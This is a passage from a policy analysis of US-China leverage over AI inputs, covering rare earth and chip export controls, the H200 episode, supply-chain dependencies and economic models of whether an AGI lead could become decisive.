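A two-month extension changes very little for rare earths. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told reporters that China could live with a short truce because the United States would not become independent of Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to keep asking for magnets. His argument is weaker over a few years. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer buy magnets and certain other materials that were mined, refined, separated or produced in China, and routine exemptions will end. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. American buyers may have found other suppliers. They may equally be unable to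 get licences, or may now be importing finished motors with Chinese magnets inside, in which case they depend on China as much as before.

### Selling chips that Beijing did not want

After Busan, Washington began to loosen its controls on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, though no longer the company's best. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States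 on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

U.S. officials approved the export of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Kessler said that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Both positions are close to Hirschman's influence effect, in which a country that keeps selling keeps its customer dependent and can still stop later.

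Then Beijing held up the imports. In August 2026 it allowed the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products in the previous quarter.

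Chinese companies wanted the chips, so Beijing was accepting a loss of computing power now to be less vulnerable later. It had reason to doubt that American supply would last, because Washington had changed its policy several times since 2022 and Democrats, who are pushing for tighter controls, take over Congress in January. A customer that has been cut off once may not become as dependent again when the supplier resumes sales. In that case, a threat to withhold H200s would have little effect on Beijing, even if it greatly worried ByteDance.

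This does not show that China can do without American chips. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies also rent such chips abroad, and Beijing objected strongly when Washington moved against this in November. One possible explanation is that Beijing wants to reserve the home market for Chinese chipmakers while Chinese AI developers keep using American chips overseas.

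Divisions within the US government also weaken its leverage, which requires both a believable threat and a believable promise to stop if the other side concedes. In 2026, Trump courted Xi and intervened to have Huang reinstated after a scandal forced him out of Nvidia. In the same weeks, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions and senators promised more. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any concession to Trump would bring lasting relief. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says Beijing blames divisions inside the administration for the latest curbs. In her view, this gives Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with the president and leave the rare earth controls suspended.

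### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

China has much less computing power than the United States. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. The United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies disclose less than they used to, so the true shares could be quite different. The figures also count machines by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Export controls on chips probably explain part of the gap, but American technology companies also spend far more on data centres, and would do so without the controls.

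The gap in model quality is smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Hass cites a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers, on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This leaderboard can make models look closer than they are, because people asking everyday questions may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal in difficult programming or research.

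A seven-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, the leader's systems can handle tasks twice as long as those of a country seven months behind. If it doubles every 89 days, as METR found for the period since 2024, they can handle tasks about five times as long. This is a rough illustration, because Epoch AI and METR measure different things, but the gap in what each country's AI can do could widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

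None of these figures shows what would have happened without the controls. A seven-month lag could mean the controls failed, since China stayed close, or that they worked, since China might otherwise have caught up. China also has strengths that chip controls don't affect. Hass points out that it produces four times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States, and that the state can put immense resources into AI. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and the outputs of American models. Controls may take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own.

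Both sides of this argument cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Melanie Sisson, another contributor to the Brookings collection, calls its success a warning that trying to obstruct China's technology sector can achieve only so much. But DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800, one of the chips designed to fall just below the 2022 thresholds. This suggests that DeepSeek was very efficient and that the first version of the rules was too loose, but it does not show that a Chinese company could reach the same level with Chinese chips alone.

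The controls have probably hampered Chinese AI companies, which would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them in other countries if Chinese ones were just as good and plentiful. But the controls clearly did not stop China from building models only months behind the best, as some supporters had hoped they would.

### Did the United States waste its leverage?

Hass thinks the controls did more harm than good. He argues that they failed to throttle China's progress, pushed Chinese companies to depend less on American products, and set off a national campaign for self-reliance. He also thinks they used up a threat that Washington might have needed later to deter an attack on Taiwan, the same trade-off Fishman describes.

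China's drive to develop its own technology began long before 2022, and the usual reply to Hass is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. If Chinese companies were going to replace American chips as soon as they could, Washington was always going to lose this leverage, and it gave up less by using it early than Hass suggests. Hass accepts that Beijing's ambition was older than the controls, but answers that the scale and speed of the campaign increased after them.

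The H200 episode gives his answer some support. Before 2022 Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, but in 2026 it held back hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. The controls are an obvious possible reason that Beijing's view of the risk changed. But Chinese chips had also improved by then, and Beijing may always have planned to replace imports once it had an alternative. The disagreement is mostly about how many years sooner China will be able to replace imports because of the controls, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of that.

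The same argument applies to China. Its use of rare earth controls in 2025 gave the United States a reason to build mines and magnet factories that had made no commercial sense while Chinese supply was cheap and reliable. China may lose its leverage more slowly than the United States because mines take so long to open. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that no Western project to refine gallium, germanium or antimony was expected to reach large scale within a year.

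### The bet on AGI

Whether Washington was right to use its leverage early also depends on what it expected to happen next. Graham Webster, who interviewed former Biden officials for *WIRED* in 2025, reported that the administration had made a high-stakes bet that holding China back would be worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. Some key officials thought a self-improving system or AGI might be close, and that the risk of China getting there first was too great to ignore. This fits Farrell's view that the controls made sense mainly as a bet on a self-improving system. If AGI is far away, or reaching it first brings no lasting advantage, the United States gave up future influence for a temporary lead.

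A simple calculation shows how much the bet depends on each belief. Let V be the value of reaching AGI first if that proves decisive, and K the cost of the controls, including the leverage they use up. The controls are worth it if

p × q × d × V + B > K

where p is the chance that AGI arrives before China can replace the chips, q is the chance that being first is decisive, d is how much the controls raise the chance that the United States gets there first, and B is any benefit that has nothing to do with AGI. Suppose p and q are each 50 percent, d is 20 percentage points and B is zero. The product of the three is 5 percent, so V must be more than 20 times K. If the chance of AGI arriving in time is only 10 percent, V must be more than 100 times K.

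The formula also shows where Farrell's argument goes too far. Slowing China's military use of AI could be valuable even if AGI never arrives, and if that benefit, B, is large enough, the controls make sense without any bet on AGI. The dispute with Hass affects the size of K. If Beijing would have replaced American chips anyway, the United States gave up less leverage, so K is smaller and justifying the bet takes less optimism about AGI.

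But the officials probably underestimated K. The harms Webster lists are lost exports and damaged relations, not retaliation against American supplies, which turned out to be what forced Washington to negotiate in 2025. Believers in decisive AGI, by contrast, can make V so large that it would justify almost any restriction on China, so their argument is little help in choosing between restrictions.

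In August 2025, Farrell wrote that the consensus behind the bet was crumbling. AI's rapid progress since then strengthens the case that AGI might come before China can replace American chips, but it does not show that being first would be decisive. American policy in 2026 did not follow either view consistently. Officials who believed that AGI was near and decisive would probably not have approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. The government also had little reason to restrict China's access to rented computing power in November if it wanted to keep China dependent on American technology.

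## Which inputs to advanced AI does each country control?

AI depends on many inputs besides the chips and rare earths that dominated the disputes of 2022 to 2026, including memory, electrical transformers and researchers. The United States imports a large share of them. The economist Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis calculated that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). About half were computing hardware, and the rest were other equipment for data centres. Many of these goods come from allies, but some of the cheapest inputs come mainly from China and are among the hardest to replace.

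### Chips and the machines that make them

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the United States and its allies have a monopoly on the software for designing advanced chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the two countries' AI industries by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Chinese AI companies still depend on American chips. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

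Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and many other tools that add and remove thin layers of material. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced lithography machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Foreign companies have about three-quarters of the overall Chinese market for chipmaking tools, but their share is shrinking. Rhodium Group found that since mid-2024, sales in China had fallen by about 3 percent a year for the five largest foreign suppliers and grown by 36 percent a year for the five largest Chinese suppliers. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese toolmakers would have half of it in a little over three years.

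That would not give China the best lithography machines. Lithography tools are the one major kind that Naura, the leading Chinese toolmaker, does not make. In Rhodium Group's pessimistic scenario for 2035, China builds an equivalent of ASML's best machines, but Rhodium presents this as a possibility, not a forecast.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips. Engineers label chipmaking generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. TSMC also supplies phone and computer makers around the world, so this ratio covers more than AI chips. Each AI chip needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Rhodium Group calculates that in 2027 China could make enough dies for between 1.2 million and just over 6 million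 Huawei AI chips, depending on how many dies work and how much factory capacity goes to AI. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 85 percent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei had Chinese-made memory for only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the others. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, trails the leaders by two to three years in ordinary memory. It planned to begin mass-producing HBM in 2026, but Rhodium Group considered its ability to do so unproven. Memory may therefore limit China's output of AI chips more than its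 factories do.

### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

Motors, robots and chipmaking tools all contain rare earth magnets. In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in these magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. These shares suggest that about a third of what China refines comes from mines in other countries.

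China's share of rare earth refining has begun to fall. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts it at 85 percent in 2025, after new projects in the United States and Malaysia increased production, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. Magnets are a bigger problem because, outside China, planned magnet production amounts to only a third of planned mining. A new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, and equipment for refineries and magnet factories can take several years to arrive. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the example of a heavily patented process that improves magnets. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

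A rare earth reserve would be a cheap way to cover a temporary loss of supply. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their exposed imports at a net operating cost of about $200 million. It also estimates that full enforcement of China's October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production at risk, though not every factory at risk would stop. A one-year reserve could last through a trade dispute but not until a new mine opened. Users can also reduce their needs, as Japan did after China restricted exports in 2010. Its demand for rare earths is now 30 percent below its 2010 level.

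Gallium goes into lasers, high-performance computers and military electronics, and has no effective substitute in many of its military uses. China makes 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, but the quantities are tiny. The United States consumed 19 tonnes in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. Idle plants in countries such as Germany and South Korea could produce an estimated 100 tonnes a year. Restarting them would cost money, and the IEA warns that only one or two companies supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Even so, replacing Chinese gallium could take much less time than replacing Chinese magnets. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, although China's ban was in force for most of the year.

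China has less control over the supply of optical fibre than its share of germanium production suggests. Germanium goes into the glass of fibre-optic cables, which data centres use in huge quantities. Rhodium Group puts China's share of production at 79 percent and warns that a shortage could stall data centre construction. But Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, another US Geological Survey summary, calls the global production data limited and hard to verify. Fibre makers use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, not the metal, and the United States bought 94 percent of its imported dioxide from Belgium and Canada between 2021 and 2024. In 2025 China's ban cut American imports of germanium metal by 67 percent, while imports of the dioxide rose by 55 percent. Between January and October that year, the European price of the metal rose by 71 percent and that of the dioxide by 30 percent. China could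 still affect the dioxide supply, because Belgium buys some Chinese metal.

### Electricity and grid equipment

China has far more spare electricity than the United States. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the capacity Rhodium projects for the United States. Most Chinese coal plants run less than half the time, so they could generate more without new construction. With Huawei's less efficient hardware, the same electricity would support only as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. That matches the total US data-centre capacity the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects in 2030, according to ColoradoBiz. China cannot use its surplus for AI without more chips, and it has no way to withhold electricity from the United States.

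China could withhold grid equipment. Data centres need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and China has about 60 percent of the world's capacity to make them, according to China Daily, a state newspaper that attributes the figure to the IEA. Techstrong.it reports that American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 by October 2025, though this count doesn't account for the units' size.

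Estimates of the wait for a transformer differ, partly because they cover different types:

- The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years for large power transformers, twice as long as in 2021.
- Wood Mackenzie put the wait for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid at more than three years in early 2026.
- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than two years for the largest transformers and more than one for most others. It also expects a large increase in factory capacity in 2026, led by the United States.

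All of these are waits in a market where China still sells. Losing Chinese supply would probably lengthen them.

### Batteries and robots

Data centres use lithium-ion batteries in their power systems, and mobile robots run on them. China is the largest refiner of most battery minerals, though Indonesia leads in nickel. According to the IEA's 2026 outlook, world battery demand grew by more than 35 percent in 2025, and nearly all the recent growth in graphite supply came from China. New producers outside China can buy key graphite-processing equipment from only a few suppliers.

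Robots allow AI to do physical work. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese companies make up 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. They are the main suppliers of the batteries, sensors, motors and actuators (the parts that move the limbs). According to Morgan Stanley, replacing all the Chinese parts in the second generation of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Other suppliers evidently exist, but few companies could sell a robot that cost nearly three times as much.

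China also installs far more industrial robots than the United States. It installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026) gives nearly 38,500 for the United States. But China's factories still depend partly on foreign robot makers, whose brands supplied 45 percent of the robots China installed. Installations of foreign brands grew by 27 percent in 2025, compared with 15 percent for Chinese brands, so the Chinese share fell by about two percentage points.

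### Capital and researchers

American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2025, up from five times as much in 2022 and 2023. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Beijing makes up part of the difference with public money, including a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry. American capital lets the United States build faster, but withholding it from China would probably put little pressure on a government that can fund its own companies.

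More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. American companies therefore depend partly on people educated in China, and training replacements would take years. China's shortage of chips makes it harder for the country to keep its researchers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China lagged in talent because it lagged in computing power.

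| Input | Main supplier | Who is exposed | Likely replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States, led by Nvidia | China, for about two-thirds of its AI computing power | No agreed estimate |
| Chipmaking tools | Foreign firms, with about 75% of the Chinese market; ASML alone for the best lithography | China | About three years to supply half its own market on current trends; longer for lithography |
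| Fabrication | Taiwan; TSMC has over 11 times Huawei and SMIC's advanced capacity | China and the United States | Years; China also needs better tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea about 85%, United States about 15% | China | Uncertain; CXMT trails by two to three years in ordinary memory |
| Refined rare earths | China 85% | United States and allies | About eight years for a new mine |
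| Rare earth magnets | China 94% | United States and allies | Beyond 2035 on current plans |
| Gallium | China 99% | United States and allies | Shorter if idle plants restart |
| Germanium | China about 79%, from weak data | American users of the metal | Uncertain for the metal; Belgium and Canada already supply the dioxide |
| Transformers | China about 60% of capacity | United States | One to four years per order |
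| Batteries | China, for most refined battery minerals | United States and allies | Uncertain |
| Humanoid robots and parts | China about 63% of the supply chain | American robot makers | Possible now, at a much higher cost |
| Capital | United States, with ten times China's data-centre spending | China, to a limited extent | Depends on state funding |
| Researchers | China educated more than half of the top group | United States | Years of training |

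### How the ranking changes as AI grows

Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of the best chips, along with memory, money and skilled researchers, so growth in training favours the United States and its allies. In the same investor call, Liang reportedly said that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked computing power. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

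Everyday use of AI depends more on the total amount of computing available. A company can send simple tasks to a small, cheap model, but millions of people and automated systems may be using AI all day, which increases demand for chips, memory, electricity, transformers and fibre. Wood Mackenzie expects American data-centre capacity to grow from around 24 gigawatts to 110 by 2030, so nearly four-fifths of the 2030 total is still unbuilt. If China stopped selling transformers, existing data centres would keep running but new ones could open late. China's government wants AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China has enough electricity for this but probably not enough chips.

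Robots and automated factories would help China most. They need magnets, batteries, precise mechanical parts, and older kinds of chips for sensing, power and motor control. A humanoid robot may contain about 1,000 of these chips, so a million robots would need about a billion. China had 40 percent of the world's capacity for making these chips in 2025, and Rhodium Group expects it to have about half by 2030. The IEA expects robotics and automation to play a growing part in demand for the rare earths used in magnets after 2030. If robots spread quickly before then, American factories would need many more magnets before most alternative suppliers were ready.

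Which country is more exposed therefore depends on which uses of AI grow first. If AI mainly does office work and research over the next few years, chips and memory will matter most and China will be more exposed. If it soon moves into factories, warehouses and vehicles, the United States will be more exposed, even if American models remain better.

### Does Washington overrate its strengths?

American policy concentrates on chips, cloud computing and models, which determine who leads in AI today. Rhodium Group looks more broadly, using market shares to score eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications. It finds that the United States and its partners dominate chips, cloud computing and applications, and have a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates raw materials and connected devices, leads in energy, and is roughly level in models.

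The firm argues that a shortage of raw materials limits the layers of technology that depend on them, because even the best chip is of little use in a data centre without cables or a robot without magnets. It also expects models to become cheap and interchangeable, so that more of the profit and influence goes to suppliers of the networks and machines that use them. It considers only China capable of eventually supplying every layer on its own.

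Inputs other than chips also matter, but market share in them is a weak measure of leverage, as the gallium and germanium figures show. Buyers can also afford to pay more for non-Chinese supply. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 percent. Refineries outside the leading countries can cost 50 percent more to run, but that extra cost is small compared with the cost of a shutdown.

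China's shortage of computing power is also strong evidence against Rhodium Group's case. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Supercomputer data from 2025 put the American lead in computing power at only five to one, but covered only a fraction of the world's machines. 80,000 Hours was arguing that the United States had room to slow AI development, so it had a reason to emphasise China's dependence. But Rhodium Group's own figures on memory, chipmaking tools and spending show that China is far from self-sufficient.

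Rhodium Group is mainly warning about the 2030s, so a chip shortage in 2026 does not prove it wrong. Its case is strongest for magnets and robots, where China's share is high and alternatives are slow or expensive. It is much less certain that China could supply every layer, because that depends on progress Chinese companies have yet to make in memory and lithography. If they are still well behind in both areas by the early 2030s and magnet factories are opening outside China, Washington's confidence will look more justified than it does now.

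### Leverage that depends on allies

The US government can restrict Nvidia's sales on its own. For most other parts of chipmaking, it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan (tools), South Korea (memory), and Taiwan (fabrication). It can pressure these partners because it claims legal authority over some foreign products that contain American technology.

The MATCH Act, which Congress considered adding to the annual defence bill in 2026, would use this authority to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories or selling spare parts for them. Without maintenance, the machines would eventually fail, so the Act would be a stronger threat than a ban on new sales, which leaves China with the equipment it already has.

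Allied companies would bear much of the cost, because they would lose business in China and Beijing could retaliate against their suppliers. As Miller points out, chipmaking tools contain rare earths. China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, so it can put pressure on one ally without breaking its truce with Washington. An ally may therefore refuse to join a restriction that the United States considers worthwhile.

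Beijing does not need such an agreement to restrict magnets, refined rare earths or gallium, because its commerce ministry can stop granting licences. But China still needs foreign ore for its refineries and foreign customers for the robots and other devices that its home market cannot absorb.

American allies could also help replace Chinese supplies. Malaysia is refining more rare earths, Australia is planning new mines, and Japan and South Korea are preparing to make more transformers and other grid equipment. American tariffs make this cooperation harder. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warns that the supply chains for chips, servers, cooling systems and transformers took decades to develop and cannot change quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States still relies on imports for AI despite the tariffs. Tolcin thinks American buyers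 imported more germanium dioxide in 2025 probably because they feared new tariffs on Canada, one of the two countries that could keep them supplied if China did not.

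## Could AGI free its first owner from dependence on the other country?

The most ambitious claim about AGI is that the first country to build it could quickly develop a substitute for anything it lost, and could also outgrow its rival so far that the rival's threats no longer mattered. If the United States could develop substitutes this quickly, it would worry much less about Chinese magnets, or about Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chip controls. China, with the same ability, would worry less about American chips.

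Outgrowing a rival doesn't necessarily end a country's dependence on it. The country might become far richer and still need a metal that only the rival refines. It might also learn to make everything it needs without growing any faster than the rival.

### Outgrowing a rival

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays fixed. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson (2025) argues tentatively that AGI could change this once it automates physical work as well as thinking. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the bigger economy would grow faster and the ratio would rise. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

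He then considers whether other countries could stop the leader by trading with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would together form a larger economy that could outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much.

But no country makes every essential product. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss of trade. If every country's output fell to a third as a result, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and very fast growth would soon replace the lost output.

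His reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of its production, while the rest of the world, which is less vulnerable, loses only one third. For every 100 units the world made before, the leader now makes 20 and the others about 27. The leader's share drops to 43 percent, and the others can outgrow it. A country that led in AI could therefore still lose by cutting off trade if it depended on imports more than the others did.

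Davidson worries most about copying. Followers don't have to repeat the leader's research, and they can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes Chinese developers gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their capabilities, a form of distillation. The leader could refuse to sell its technology abroad, but AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson expects that American AI systems would instruct workers in, say, German factories, so most of the new machines would be outside the United States. He leaves open whether American companies would own them. He concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

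### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this dispute mathematically. He examines when an early lead in AGI fades and when it compounds until the follower can no longer catch up through its own policies, an outcome he calls a decisive economic advantage.

In the model, a country's output depends on its capital, its technology and its labour, which includes both people and AI:

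output = capital^0.3 × (technology × labour)^0.7

The model then compares a leader and a follower by the gaps between them:

- x is the gap in technology, meaning how productive AI and other methods are wherever a country uses them.
- z is the gap in deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does.
- h is the gap in AI hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply.
- k is the gap in all other capital, such as machines and buildings.
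- y is the resulting gap in income per person.

All the gaps are logarithms, so zero means that the two are level and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The production formula then gives

y = 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z)

with h in place of z when a hardware shortage limits deployment. Three more equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in x = head start + a × x + b × (the smaller of z and h)

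change in z = head start + c × x + d × z − t × (z − h, if positive)

change in h = head start + m × y + e × h

The head starts last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. After that, the outcome depends on the other numbers.

| Number | What it measures | Range that Sytsma simulated |
|---|---|---|
| a | Whether a technology lead shrinks as the follower copies it (negative) or grows because better AI builds better AI (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
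| b | How much AI improves through being used | 0 to 1 |
| c | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| d | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| e | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| m | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| t | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If investment in other capital is fast, k immediately matches the lead in productivity, and y is x + z. If it is slow, k closes only 7 to 12 percent of its distance from y each year.

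When hardware is plentiful, the two countries converge if

a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so the follower closes about a fifth of each gap every year. Their product is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the gap closes. If b and c are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gap widens, because the leader learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel, and it can occur without self-improving AI. If AI does improve itself, a is positive, and the second condition always fails because d is negative.

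When hardware is scarce, the conditions for convergence become

a + e + m < 0 and a × (e + m) > b × m

Let a and e both be −0.2 and b be 0.9. If m is 0.01, the left side of the second condition is 0.038 and the right side is 0.009, so the gap closes. If m is 0.1, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so the gap widens. A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first, but it can later protect the lead because the richer country can afford to add capacity faster. Slow investment delays these changes, but it cannot make the countries converge when the equations for technology and deployment already imply divergence. When hardware is scarce, slow investment adds further conditions for convergence, and the second condition must still hold.

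### How much the simulations prove

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from these ranges. The countries converged in 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

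In another RAND model, covering 2025 to 2045, adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster a year. If that were the only difference in growth between two countries, the leader's income relative to the other's would only about double in 20 years.

The shares in Sytsma's results depend on the range of values he chose to simulate, so they are not probabilities. He drew values of *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the simulations included self-improving AI from the start and had to diverge. Hundredfold gaps occurred in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 simulations without it, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware.

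The upper limit for *a* is a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggesting that automated AI research could make software progress three to six times faster. He uses a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. No data support the last assumption. A fixed fourfold speed-up would also widen the gap by the same amount each year, whereas a positive *a* makes the gap widen faster as it grows. A positive *a* would be justified only if each improvement in AI sped up research further.

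The model also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, which is a stronger condition than AGI matching human performance on cognitive tasks. A decisive advantage is still possible when an appendix relaxes this assumption. The model further assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under human control, and that the numbers in the table never change.

The model leaves out trade, which is its most important omission for the question of dependence. Each country makes a single product from its own capital and labour, and one number represents all its AI hardware, so a shortage of a specific input such as gallium cannot occur in the model. The model can show how a leader might outgrow its rival, but not that the leader would stop being vulnerable. Sytsma also does not claim that economic dominance would let the leader compel anyone.

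He does test what a follower could achieve by interfering once the leader is five times richer. One strategy combines tight controls on computing power with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting before the gap reached five to one worked better, but still prevented a hundredfold gap in only about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI.

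A Chinese ban on magnets or transformers would be a measure of this kind. It would damage an American lead built on new data centres more than one built on self-improving software. But the simulated measures only slow the leader somewhat, and none cuts off an input completely, so they may understate what China could do.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The evidence that *a* is positive is suggestive at best. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, but these figures don't show how much faster the work became.

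If AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 74 percent, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A threefold speed-up, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, would require AI to do two-thirds of the work, and a sixfold speed-up would require five-sixths. These are large shares, but a company that went from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months could plausibly reach them within a few years.

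The true speed-up could be larger than 1.35, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because AI's work takes time too and researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. METR measured rapid growth in the length of task that AI can complete. That growth fits with AI-assisted research, but companies were also spending far more on computing power over the same period, which would have produced some of it anyway.

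Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so the American advantage would grow only if the leader gained more from AI than the follower did and kept that gain. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. That does not suggest a runaway American lead, but the finding predates most of the change that Anthropic reported. If self-improvement were starting to favour the United States, the lag should lengthen over the next year or two. A longer lag would not prove this, however, because American chip controls could also cause it.

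### Thinking faster than anyone can build

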